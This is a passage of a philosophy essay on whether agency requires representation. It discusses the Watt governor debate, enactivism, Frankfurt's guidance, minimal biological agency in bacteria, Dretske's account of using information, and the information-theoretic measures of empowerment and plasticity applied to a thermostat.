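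Once the arms have settled, the angle has no velocity or acceleration, so the first two terms must cancel. Unless the arms are hanging straight down, this means that cos θ = g/(l n²ω²). For example, arms half a metre long settle at about 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute, and at about 60 degrees when it turns 60 times a minute. Below about 42 turns a minute, they hang straight down.

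The equation treats the engine's speed as fixed, as if the valve were disconnected. In a working engine, the speed continuously affects the angle of the arms, which moves the valve and so changes the speed. A full description therefore needs a second equation for ω.

Van Gelder gave four reasons for rejecting the natural view that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Bechtel answers each of them in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*.

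The first is that ordinary explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that these explanations still involve representations if they rely on one thing standing in for another, whatever word they use. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that the valve mechanism could use, and nobody can understand the machine without seeing this.

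Van Gelder also pointed out that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, but says that the angle also has a user, because the valve mechanism uses it as an indicator of speed.

Van Gelder also denied that the angle of the arms even properly correlates with the engine's speed. The arms take time to move, so if the engine suddenly loses its load and speeds up, they are briefly at the angle for a lower speed. Bechtel considers this only a case of misrepresentation, which any theory of representation should allow.

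Van Gelder's deepest reason was that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another. Bechtel sees no conflict, because something can stand in for a thing and also help to change it. When a cook tastes the soup and adds salt, she learns from the taste how salty the soup is, and the taste also leads her to make it saltier.

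On the strict definition, Bechtel seems to be right. The angle of the governor's arms stands for the engine's speed, guides the valve by doing so, and can misrepresent the speed. Meeting this definition doesn't take much, since the metal strip in the thermostat also meets it. Brinck and Gärdenfors's stricter condition would exclude both.

But Bechtel's reply concerns the engine's actual speed, not its desired speed. The computational governor compares the two, so it needs something that stands for the desired speed. A simple version of Watt's governor makes no such comparison and has no dial. The engine's settling speed depends on the arms, the linkage and the valve together. So even if the governor represents the actual speed, it can keep the engine near a target without a separate state that represents the target. Van Gelder offered the governor as a model of how some cognition might work,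 not as a cognitive system itself.

### Catching a ball

Some philosophers who liked this approach still wanted to keep a thinner notion of representation for explaining action. Gallagher (2015), in *Re-presenting representations*, discusses three versions:

- Andy Clark and Rick Grush proposed that circuits in the brain emulate the body. While you are reaching for a ball, such a circuit predicts where your hand is about to be, so its state stands in for a position that your hand has not reached yet.
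- Michael Wheeler, following Clark, proposed "action-oriented representations". These are temporary maps, centred on the agent, that encode the surroundings as possibilities for action. They tell you how to get round a chair, and need not describe the chair.
- Mark Rowlands pointed to the small adjustments that make up an action, such as the positioning of a pianist's fingers while she plays Chopin. In an experiment by Alfred Yarbus, people looked at a painting in which a visitor arrives in a room. Their eyes took different paths when they had to judge the people's ages and when they had to remember the clothes, though they did not consciously control these movements.

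Rowlands claimed that such movements are representational. On his account, they carry information about something and have the function of tracking it. They can also misrepresent it, combine with other movements, and are "decouplable" from what they track, meaning that they can occur when it is absent.

Gallagher first argued against all three proposals in *Are minimal representations still representations?* His main objection concerns decoupling. If you remember catching a ball, you represent a ball that is no longer there. A circuit that helps you catch a ball cannot be decoupled in this way, because it can predict your hand's next position only from your latest movements and what you now see of the ball. If you cut it off from these, it is no longer part of the catch. Clark and Grush conceded that their emulators are not fully decouplable, and Wheeler dropped the requirement. Rowlands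 replied that being wrong is enough for decoupling. If your fingers point up when they should point down, they are decoupled from the path of the ball. Gallagher answered that people can imagine an action without misrepresenting it, so decoupling cannot simply be error.

Rowlands also holds that these finger movements are representational without being representations, because a representation has to explain behaviour and the movements *are* behaviour. Gallagher objects that the position of the player's fingers surely helps to explain why the player caught or dropped the ball. So if the movements meet all the other conditions, Rowlands should call them representations. Gallagher would rather give up the word "representation" and explain the catch by the way the player's body adjusts to the ball from moment to moment.

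Gallagher seems right that decoupling is different from error, but only detached representations have to be decouplable. His objection leaves open whether catching a ball involves cued representations, like a chicken's representation of a hawk. He accepts that the catcher's movements track things fallibly but denies that they carry information *for the agent*. An observer could work out the size of a cup from the shape of a hand reaching for it, but the person reaching does not use her hand to find out the cup's size.

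This is plausible for the hand but less so for Clark and Grush's emulator, because on the usual account the brain compares the predicted position with the feedback and corrects the movement if they differ. So something within the system uses the prediction, and the prediction can be wrong.

### What the frog snaps at

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further than Gallagher. As enactivists, they explain minds by an organism's active dealings with its surroundings. They hold that basic minds are directed at things, in Steiner's sense, without having any content that could be true or false. Raleigh sets out and criticises their view in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*.

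A frog snaps its tongue at flies, but also at pellets and shadows. According to popular theories of representation, a state of the frog has the function of tracking flies, so it represents a fly and is false when there is only a pellet. Hutto and Myin accept that the state has this function but deny that it can be false. In their view, the snapping is directed at flies because eating flies met the needs of the frog's ancestors. A frog that snaps at a pellet has responded inappropriately, but it has not represented anything falsely. Content appears only with social practices in which people use public symbols and hold one another to norms for using them.

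Hutto and Myin accept that adults have true and false beliefs. Like Davidson, they connect content with language and social life, but unlike him, they hold that creatures with neither can still be directed at objects. An infant too young to use symbols, for example, could reach for a toy without representing it.

One reason Hutto and Myin give is what they call the Hard Problem of Content. Smoke varies with fire, but smoke is not true or false, and they think nobody has explained in scientifically respectable terms how content could come from relations of this kind. They also argue that content would play no part in causing behaviour. If the content of a frog's internal state depends on what helped the frog's ancestors, it depends on events long ago, which cannot move the frog's tongue now.

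Raleigh replies that the argument about causes would count equally against Hutto and Myin. On their own account, the same ancient events determine what the snapping is directed at. They also face an old puzzle about whether the target is flies, flying food, or whatever improves the frog's chances of having offspring. If this vagueness is harmless in simple directedness, as they sometimes suggest, their opponents can say the same about simple contents.

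The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented an example that is a problem for both sides. Creatures called kimus live near a hill, and predators called snorfs roam past it every morning. A mutation gives one kimu a fondness for red things. Each morning it sees something red on the hilltop, climbs up, and so misses the snorfs. It has many descendants, who do the same. If the function of a state determines what it is about, their fondness for red is really about avoiding snorfs, even if no living kimu has ever met one. This is hard to believe, whether we say "about" or "directed at".

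Failing does seem to be different from being false. A key that does not fit a lock has failed, but it isn't false. The frog is a harder case. If some state inside the frog has the function of tracking flies, and guides the tongue by tracking them, it is not clear what calling the state "false" would add to calling the response "inappropriate". The two sides disagree about whether the frog's kind of error is enough for representation.

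### The absent and the abstract

Even if all these examples succeed, they may be too easy. *Doing without representing?* (Clark and Toribio 1994) raises this objection, now the main one to the whole approach. The robots and the governor have to deal only with things that are present and affecting them. Clark and Toribio contrast these cases with "representation-hungry" problems, which concern things that are absent or abstract.

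Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, explains the terms "absent" and "abstract". Tomorrow's coffee is absent because it can't send you any signal today, even though you may already be buying beans for it. Things are abstract, in this sense, if they do send signals but the signals are too varied or messy to rely on. The pope's belongings are abstract because his ring, robes and staff look nothing alike, so you can't pick them out by responding to a single feature.

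Clark and Toribio's own example concerns macaques. When these monkeys fight, the support of a high-ranking female often decides the outcome, and she tends to support monkeys who groom her. Other monkeys often avoid contests with a macaque they have seen grooming such a female, even long after the grooming has stopped. At first sight, they must represent something about who groomed whom and about the females' rank in the group.

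Clark and Toribio do not take this to prove that representations are necessary, since they accept that someone might find an unexpected explanation that does without them. They object that the sceptics have generalised from insects and governors to everything. They also prefer a continuum of kinds and degrees of representation to a simple choice between having representations and lacking them.

Degenaar and Myin (2014), in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, reply that these cases cannot advance the debate. In their view, whether thinking about absent things requires representation depends on whether more basic cognition does. This reply has some appeal, because although something in the monkey must have lasted after the grooming ended, what lasted need not have content. Seeing the grooming may have changed how the monkey responds to the groomer, as training changes the connections in one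 of Dreyfus's networks.

That might well explain simple avoidance. But suppose the high-ranking female died, and the monkey at once stopped avoiding her former groomers, before it had any new experience of them. A changed response to the groomers would not explain this, because nothing would have happened to change it back. The monkey would have to connect the groomers with a female who is no longer there, and a state that did this would look much more like a representation. We can't tell whether the monkey has such a state just from the fact that its avoidance lasts.

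Facchin has a different reply. He argues that the challenge wrongly presupposes that the information people and animals need for these tasks is generally missing from their surroundings, so that they must supply it from within. The person who buys coffee for tomorrow, for example, is in a supermarket with signs over the aisles and labels on the packets, and she may have a shopping list.

This usefully corrects the idea that we think about absent things without using information from our surroundings. But it shows only that such information is *generally* available, and doesn't cover cases in which the information is missing. Schlosser's traveller gets up early to catch a plane without having to remind herself why, and there may be nothing in her dark bedroom to indicate the reason. Clark and Toribio need only some cases of this kind to resist the claim that no cognition involves representations.

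### Not needed or not there

An agent may have representations even if we can explain its action without mentioning them. Raleigh uses Dennett's example of an electronic calculator. In principle, we could predict what it will display from the physics of its parts, without mentioning addition. The calculator could still be adding, and it could still be correct to say that one part of it carries the one.

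The same is true of the governor. Its equation has terms for an angle and a speed and no term for representation, but Bechtel can accept all of it. To conclude from it that the angle represents nothing, van Gelder needs a further premise, such as that we should believe in representations only if our best explanations require them. This principle is reasonable for states that nobody can observe directly, but it supports a general denial of representations only if explanations without them are at least as good in every case. That is most doubtful when behaviour concerns things that are absent or abstract.

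Enactivists differ over how much to claim. Raleigh favours the weaker view that explanations need not always mention representations, and allows that research may show representations to be useful in some cases. Hutto and Myin think that ascribing content to parts of the brain is a confusion. Anthony Chemero believes that representational views are mistaken but doesn't argue for this directly, because he thinks nobody finds such arguments convincing. Instead, he offers explanations that do without representations and lets people see how well they work.

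Raleigh also suspects that some of the disagreement is only about words. Hutto and Myin deny that a rat's brain consults a map of its surroundings, but they accept that it exploits map-like properties. Baker and colleagues call for a test that disrupts the rat's brain activity, but this would not settle the disagreement, because both sides could accept the result and describe it in their own terms. Asking how far the rat controls where it goes may be a more useful way to find out whether it is an agent.

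## Control of behaviour and use of information as a criterion of agency

Perhaps a rat in a maze is an agent because of how it guides its running, whatever else happens in its brain. Some philosophers who hold this view emphasise control, because the rat can correct its course or stop. Others emphasise information, because the rat turns left when a smell signals food on the left. Control and the use of information usually occur together, since it is hard to steer without any information about where you are going, but the two criteria face different problems.

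### The spider and the coasting car

Discussions of control as a criterion of agency usually start with Harry Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978). Frankfurt thought that the mark of action is the agent's guidance of a movement while it is going on, and that causal theorists were wrong to look for it in what happened before the movement began.

Frankfurt built the idea of guidance from the simpler idea of purposive behaviour, in which adjustments to the behaviour's course make up for forces that would otherwise interfere with it. But being purposive isn't enough to make behaviour an action. As Carter explains, your pupils dilate when the light fades, and this movement is purposive, but it is guided by a mechanism in you rather than by you.

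An agent can guide a movement without doing anything to it. Frankfurt imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the wheel or the brake. He is still guiding the car, because he is ready and able to intervene. Control therefore depends partly on what the agent would have done if things had gone differently, so a film of the journey might not show whether anyone was in control.

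Frankfurt also thought that the contrast between acting and being moved applies well beyond human beings. A spider walking along the ground is doing something, but it is not if a boy ties strings to its legs and pulls them in the same pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the walking as a low-level kind of active doing, in which the spider directly controls its legs. If we can see this difference without crediting the spider with intentions, then the difference cannot depend on intentions.

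*Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we can be sure that spiders lack intentions, and points to research on spider cognition. Some jumping spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, and a defender of the causal theory could say that these spiders intend to reach it. Frankfurt can answer that we did not have to know about the detours to tell the walking spider from the one on strings. This is true, but it only shows that intention is not part of our concept of action. People could tell water from oil long before they knew what water was made of, and guidance in a spider might likewise turn out to consist in states that represent where it is going.

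A similar worry applies to the driver. He is ready to brake because, presumably, he wants to stay on the road. If his readiness consists only of such wants and beliefs, the causal theorist has lost very little. Later defenders of guidance resist this. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* holds that control, rather than the causes of a movement, distinguishes an action, and other writers have used guidance to explain habitual and automatic actions without citing mental states as causes. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds existing versions of this approach problematic and recommends going back to Anscombe. The main difficulty remains that the pupil of the eye and the driver's hands both make adjustments, and saying that only the hands are under the *agent's* guidance uses the notion we wanted to explain.

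### Behaviour of the whole organism

Tyler Burge, who criticised Davidson's view of belief as over-intellectual, tried to explain without appealing to representation what it is for the creature itself to be in control. In Burge (2009), *Primitive agency and natural norms*, and in a book the following year, he describes a "primitive agency" that consists in coordinated, functional behaviour by the whole organism. The behaviour has to come from the organism's central capacities and not just from one of its subsystems. The pupil's dilation therefore does not count, but the swimming of a paramecium does, because this single-celled creature moves by beating the tiny hairs on its surface in a coordinated way. Burge accepts that some creatures have representations, but he thinks that representation begins with perception and that agency is older.

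Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, objects that nobody could test this account, because Burge gives no way to tell which capacities are central. Pollon considers the cell nucleus and the central nervous system as candidates, but a paramecium has no nervous system, and a bacterium has no nucleus either. Counting everything that passes through the central nervous system would not help, since that would include the knee-jerk reflex, which passes through the spinal cord. Pollon concludes that the account is trivial if no observation could show that a movement did *not* come from central capacities.

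This seems too harsh, because there is a rough test that does not depend on anatomy, which is whether a movement changes when the creature's other needs change. Your knee jerks in much the same way whether you are hungry, cold or late for work, but you would stop walking towards the kitchen if you smelled smoke. Pollon's own proposal is close to this. He argues that many simple organisms move towards whatever place is best overall, given several features of their surroundings that may conflict, rather than responding to one feature at a time. The single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas*, for instance, needs light but has to avoid light strong enough to damage it. Pollon calls this "utopic behaviour" and takes it to be the basic biological form of agency.

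Pollon also insists that a criterion of basic agency should neither require representation nor rule it out. We do not yet know how simple an organism can be and still be an agent, or exactly which organisms represent things. A criterion that settled by definition which organisms represent things would not help us investigate how agency and representation are related.

### Three conditions and a bacterium

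*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) is the best-known attempt to say what a minimal agent is. It defines an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within an environment. Each part of this definition sets a condition, and the gut bacterium *E. coli* is a good test case. It swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles briefly, and sets off in a new, more or less random direction. As it swims, its receptors compare the present concentration of a substance such as sugar with the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so it goes further in good directions than in bad ones and gradually gets closer to the sugar.

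An agent must be an individual, distinct from its surroundings. We can treat a table, a lamp and a pen as one system, the "workplace", but they form a unit only because we find it convenient to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think much the same is true of most robots, which count as individuals only because bolts join their parts and a designer judges their performance as a whole. If every agent needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, we would have to ask who distinguishes the observer. A bacterium does this for itself by making the membrane that separates it from the water, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals that make more membrane.

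Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, suggest a similar thought experiment, in which something is moved from its place to a random spot elsewhere in its normal environment. A free-living cell will usually carry on, but a gene or a kidney won't unless somebody reconnects it in the right way. Bourrat and Barron use this only to pick out *candidates* for having goals, and they leave open whether a bacterium in a gradient represents anything.

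A bacterium and the water around it constantly affect each other, but only the bacterium acts. One explanation for this asymmetry is that the bacterium supplies the energy. It drives its own flagella, whereas a speck of dust drifts. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that this does not work for a gliding bird, which lets the wind carry it and barely moves its wings. The bird is in the same position as Frankfurt's driver. Another explanation is statistical. Changes in the agent come before changes in the environment and help to predict them. But the usual statistical measures rest on assumptions that a complex system may not satisfy, and Barandiaran and colleagues doubt that temporal correlations are enough. Their criterion is that the agent, as a whole, adjusts how it and its environment affect each other. The bird does this by tilting its wing slightly, and the bacterium by tumbling.

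**Norms.** When the hand of a patient with Parkinson's disease trembles, the energy comes from her, but the trembling is not something she does, because it is not regulated by any standard that it could meet or fail to meet. A bacterium's swimming can go well or badly, and not only in a biologist's opinion, because the bacterium will die if it doesn't feed. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define an agent as a self-maintaining organisation that helps to sustain itself by regulating its interactions with its environment.

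A thermostat fails at least two of these conditions. Nothing it does keeps it in existence, and the people in the house set the standard by which it succeeds or fails. Fulda makes this point in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* by calling the goals of machines such as thermostats and guided missiles derivative and those of organisms intrinsic.

The condition about norms is the hardest to get right. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food, because they happen to fit its receptors. This swimming does nothing to sustain the bacterium. We could judge it by what such swimming usually does, or by what helped the bacterium's ancestors, but then the standard would not come from what the bacterium is now doing to keep itself going. Some animals also act against their own survival. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate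 so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season, yet it would be odd to deny that they are acting. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) extends the approach from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, and any such extension needs norms other than staying alive.

### Signals from the goal

Long before Frankfurt, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gave a simple account of purpose that made information central. It proposed to study objects, living or not, by looking only at their inputs and outputs. It called behaviour purposeful if the object supplies the energy for it and we can interpret it as directed at some final condition. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, but a clock is not, because its movement does not tend towards any final condition, even though somebody made it for a purpose.

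The torpedo is special because it uses negative feedback. It detects the difference between where it is heading and where the target is, and steers to reduce that difference. Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguished this from positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, where part of the output adds to the input signal instead of correcting it. They also noted that if the correction is badly damped, the machine overshoots, turns back too hard, overshoots further the other way, and misses. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head. Such a patient's hand is steady at rest, but if she tries to bring a glass of water to her mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

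Some feedback involves prediction. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a higher order of prediction, because the thrower has to anticipate the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how many orders of prediction they can manage.

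This account does not require the torpedo to represent its goal, and it makes purpose scientifically acceptable without having the future influence the past. But some cases are difficult for it. A frog strikes at a fly so fast that no signal from the fly could correct the strike once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, yet they also said that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, because some signal from the goal is needed at some time. They counted a bird's soaring as passive because the wind supplies the energy, but the gliding bird and the coasting driver are counterexamples to that reasoning. And someone who purposely searches her flat for keys that she left at work gets no signals from the keys.

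The more basic problem is that a thermostat also has negative feedback. Anyone who thinks a thermostat is not an agent needs a more demanding account of using information.

### Used because of what it indicates

Fred Dretske, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among the defenders of the causal theory, gave such an account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He started from the fact that something can carry information and have effects without having those effects *because* of the information. For example, a soprano's high note may shatter a glass. The words she is singing have a meaning, but the glass would have shattered even if they had meant something else or nothing.

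Suppose that a rat hears a tone whenever a lever is working, and that pressing the lever then brings food. Some state of the rat's brain responds to the tone from the beginning, but it makes the rat press only after some training. On Dretske's account, the rat's brain came to be organised in this way because the state indicated that the lever was working, and pressing at such times brought food. If the tone had come at random, the rat would not have learned to press when it heard it. So what the state indicates helps to explain what the rat does, whereas the meaning of the soprano's words did not help to explain why the glass shattered.

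The same test gives a different result for the thermostat. Its metal strip controls the heating because the strip's bending indicates the temperature. But this is so only because an engineer knew what the bending indicated and connected the strip accordingly, without the thermostat learning anything.

Dretske's account is probably the best explanation we have of what it means to use information and not merely to be affected by something that carries it. But such a strong condition on use brings representation back, which is awkward for anyone who hoped to do without it. Dretske said that once learning has given the state its role in guiding behaviour, the state has the *function* of indicating that the lever is working. If the experimenter then plays the tone with the lever disconnected, the state is in error. Because the state stands for something, guides behaviour by doing so, and can be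 wrong, it meets the strict definition of a representation.

One might try to avoid this by appealing to evolution instead of learning. Dretske discussed marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which is also downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would harm them. If you hold a bar magnet over them, they swim up and die. No individual bacterium learned to swim this way. Dretske held that natural selection can explain why there are such bacteria but not why a particular one swims as it does, so he would not say that the bacterium moves for reasons of its own. Philosophers such as Millikan, who base representation on evolved function, disagree, but on their view the magnet represents the direction of safe water. So whether we appeal to learning or to evolution, we seem to get either no genuine use of information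 or a use that involves representation.

This is a serious problem for the claim that some agents have no representations, but less of one for the claim that control and use of information are what *make* something an agent. Representation might be only a by-product of them. Besides, Dretske's rat has to represent that the lever is working, but it doesn't follow that the rat represents food as its goal. Someone who thinks that goal-directed behaviour can occur without a represented goal could therefore accept everything Dretske said about the tone.

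### Reasons without concepts

If a thermostat uses information without being an agent, and full human reasoning is too much to require of a rat, then agency should require something in between. Hurley tries to describe it in *Making sense of animals*.

Classical conditioning is at the lower end. If food always arrives in a certain place, an animal will begin to salivate there. If an experimenter then changes the arrangement so that salivating prevents the food from coming, the animal still salivates, which shows that it does not salivate *in order to* get food. It will also keep approaching the place where food used to arrive, even if approaching now stops the food from appearing. These responses use information about where food is, but they aren't sensitive to whether responding brings food.

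Conceptual abilities are at the upper end. Someone who has the concept of danger can apply it to dogs, investments and other people's travel plans, and can draw conclusions unrelated to her present needs. Hurley calls this "inferential promiscuity".

In between, according to Hurley, an animal's means and ends can vary independently. If one way of getting something fails, the animal can try another. It can also respond differently to the same object, depending on what it is after. So neither what it perceives nor what it wants is enough to determine what it does. This gives its behaviour a rough structure, in which ends and means recombine, but not the fine structure of a sentence or a concept. The animal can also make mistakes, by choosing a means that does not suit its end. Hurley thinks that such an animal has reasons of its own, which she compares to islands because it may have them only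 in certain contexts.

Sarah Boysen's experiments with a chimpanzee called Sheba show what such an island might look like. When Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, that dish went to another chimpanzee and she got the remaining one. She kept pointing to the larger amount, so she got the smaller one. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned, Sheba pointed to the smaller number and got more sweets. She seems to have been able to act on the rule when dealing with symbols but not when looking at food. A creature with fully general concepts would presumably not have had this trouble.

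Hurley thinks that whether an animal has reasons depends on what it can do, and that different mechanisms might give it this ability. She doesn't require an agent to be conscious of her reasons, or the brain to contain parts that correspond to ends and means. Her position therefore doesn't directly settle whether representation is necessary. But she speaks freely of perceptions and intentions, and it is hard to see how an animal could keep the same end while changing its means unless something in it stayed the same and maintained that end.

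It is also unclear how simple an organism can be and still belong in the middle ground. Fulda describes a single-celled pond organism, *Stentor roeseli*, that responds to persistent irritation with a series of different avoidance behaviours in a non-random order. It may bend away, contract, or let go of its support and swim off. This looks a little like trying another means to the same end, but a fixed list of responses, each starting when the last has failed, would produce the same behaviour. To tell these apart, we would need to know whether *Stentor* skips to a later response when an earlier one could not work.

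### An empty concept?

Some biologists think such questions are a waste of time. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne argue that the agency of organisms in general is "a concept without a research program". They criticise the claim that every organism, with or without a nervous system, determines its own behaviour in pursuit of goals, and that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain this.

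DiFrisco and Gawne argue that behaviour does not reveal goals. Some theorists say that a system has a goal if it tends to reach the same end from different starting points and despite disturbances. But animals reliably tend towards death, and towards being near the ground, and these are not their goals. DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that no experiment could show that the organism "as a whole", and not some part of it, controls what it does. Scientists test whether something is a cause by changing it and seeing what happens. They can change a protein, or the temperature, but they can't change a whole yeast cell without changing its parts. Finally, DiFrisco and Gawne think that the word "agency" explains nothing. Biologists explain the healing of a wound by describing signals between cells and how natural selection shaped them. Adding that the organism has agency, and is pursuing the goal of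 being healed, does not help anyone predict when a wound will fail to heal.

Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, answers that this is a category error, because agency is a phenomenon that has mechanisms, like photosynthesis, rather than a rival explanation. Nobody asks what photosynthesis explains that the absorption of light and the transfer of electrons do not. Natural selection may explain why hares run from foxes, but it does not explain why a particular hare turned left at a particular moment, which depends on the ground, how tired the hare is and how close the fox is. Ball would like a general theory of how creatures combine such factors, and he admits that some defenders of agency have made the stronger claims that DiFrisco and Gawne attack.

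Ball seems right that something can be both a product of natural selection and an agent, just as eyes are products of natural selection and still see. But his reply makes a criterion of agency more important, as one of his own examples shows. He says that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, pursues a bacterium much as a fox pursues a hare, though with simpler feedback between sensing and movement. But phages cannot swim or steer, and they drift until they bump into a bacterium. On any account of agency as control, the bacterium may be an agent, but the phage's drifting does not make it one.

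The argument about wholes and parts is good against Burge, and perhaps against Barandiaran and colleagues' claim that an agent as a whole drives itself. It is weaker against Hurley and the rough test about other needs. An experimenter can change how hungry an animal is, or block its usual route, and see whether its behaviour changes in a way that makes sense. These interventions change parts and properties, but the results can show how well the parts work together.

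Others think the dispute is partly about how literally to take the word "agency". In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, says that the agency she has in mind is a physical process involving no desire or intention. In the same article, the philosopher Samir Okasha complains that "agency" is often only a fancy synonym for the ability to respond differently in different conditions. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, hold that biologists cannot do without the idea of organisms as agents, but that agency is not a property of organisms in the way that mass is. A way of measuring agency would help most, and the biologist Henry Potter also asks for one in Quanta Magazine.

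### Agency in bits

Computer scientists have proposed measures of how much an agent can affect what it later observes, and of how much its observations affect what it does. They call these "empowerment" and "plasticity". Both measures use bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The information that X carries about Y is the amount by which learning X reduces one's uncertainty about Y:

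I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y beforehand, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that is left once X is known.

As *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) recounts, Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005 as the most information that a series of actions can carry to the state that follows. Their agent had to carry out the whole series without looking. Capdepuy allowed it to respond to observations on the way, which requires "directed information". This counts, step by step, what one sequence adds to the prediction of another beyond what the other's own past already provides. Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, generalise the idea, and their definitions come to this:

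- Empowerment is the maximum of I(actions → later observations), over all the ways of acting open to an agent of that kind, in a given environment.
- Plasticity is the maximum of I(observations → later actions), over a set of environments, for an agent with a given way of acting.

For example, a very simple thermostat takes one reading, "cold" or "warm", and turns the heater on if it is cold and off if it is warm. Then it takes another reading.

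To find the thermostat's plasticity, we keep its rule fixed and choose the surroundings that let its readings carry the most information to its actions. If cold and warm readings are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether the heater will go on, and knowing the reading removes it. The reading therefore carries one bit to the action. It could not carry more, because there are only two possible actions, so the thermostat's plasticity is 1 bit.

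For empowerment, keep the house as it is and choose how to work the heater. Suppose that the next reading is warm nine times out of ten if the heater was on, and cold nine times out of ten if it was off. If someone turns the heater on half the time, regardless of the first reading, there is one bit of uncertainty about the next reading. Learning what the heater did leaves an uncertainty of

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

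The action therefore carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and no other way of working the heater would do better. Two other devices in the same house make a useful comparison:

| Device | Plasticity | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer with a display | 1 bit | 0 |
| Heater on a timer that works at random | 0 | 0.53 bits |
| Thermostat | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

The thermostat both responds to the temperature and affects it, whereas the thermometer only responds to it and the random timer only affects it. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is best thought of as an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. If so, the thermostat is an agent and the other two are not.

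This is a neat way to combine control with use of information without mentioning goals or representations. Unfortunately, it also makes the room an agent. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. This is not surprising, since what the thermostat observes is what the room does to it. Therefore, if the thermostat scores above zero on both measures, so does the room. We cannot tell from these measures which of the two is acting on the other, which is what Barandiaran and colleagues wanted their asymmetry condition to settle.

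The result for the thermostat also depends on imagining that somebody might operate the heater differently. The real thermostat follows one rule, so the first reading settles what the heater will do, and learning what the heater did adds nothing to one's prediction of the next reading. If we allow only this rule, the thermostat's empowerment is zero. This is an extreme case of the trade-off that Abel and colleagues prove between the two measures. A loose wire that sometimes made the heater ignore the reading would raise the thermostat's empowerment above zero, but such a fault would be a poor reason to call the thermostat an agent.

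### What the thermostat lacks

A bacterium scores poorly on these measures. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sugar concentration is rising half the time, and that the bacterium's probability of tumbling next is 0.1 when the concentration is rising and 0.3 when it is falling. The bacterium's behaviour then reflects only about 0.05 bits of information about the change in concentration, compared with the thermostat's full bit at each step. Real bacteria may do no better. Henry Mattingly and colleagues reported in 2021 that *E. coli* climbs gradients with much less than the one bit needed to know whether it is going the right way. It succeeds by making many slightly biased choices.

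So if the bacterium is more of an agent than the thermostat, as most people on this side of the debate believe, the difference must lie in what the information is for, not in how much of it there is. One can say, with Barandiaran and colleagues, that the bacterium's swimming serves the bacterium. But then control and use of information are not sufficient for agency, and much of the difference depends on the extra condition about norms. Or one can say that a thermostat is an extremely simple agent. Dennett, who was willing to ascribe beliefs to thermostats, would have accepted this. But if thermostats are agents too, the claim that bacteria are agents is not very interesting.

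Outward effects may not be necessary either. A completely paralysed woman may be adding up numbers in her head. Adding is something she does, and she can stop, or notice a mistake and correct it. But nothing she does affects what she later senses, so her empowerment is zero if we count only sensory observations. We could also count her later thoughts as observations, but then we would need to decide which events inside her are actions, which is the same question we faced about pupils.

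Control seems necessary for agency, at least as a capacity. It is hard to think of anything that acts but could not, in any circumstances, have started, corrected or stopped what it was doing. Even the frog, which cannot correct its strike, could have held it back.

Many people prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that fixed criteria can't divide it into all or nothing. DiFrisco and Gawne have a good reply to one version of this view. The wingless ancestors of birds had no lesser degree of flight, because they could not fly at all. Similarly, a bacterium's correcting its course need not be a faint form of what you do when you choose a career. But the reply does not apply to differences of degree in an ability that the simpler creature clearly has. A bacterium corrects its course, and a cat does so better. The cat can also keep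 its goal and look for another way to reach it, which the bacterium, as far as we know, cannot do. Hurley is probably right that there are several kinds of flexibility here. An animal can have one without another, as when a rat keeps approaching food that its approach drives away, yet approaches less once it no longer wants the food.

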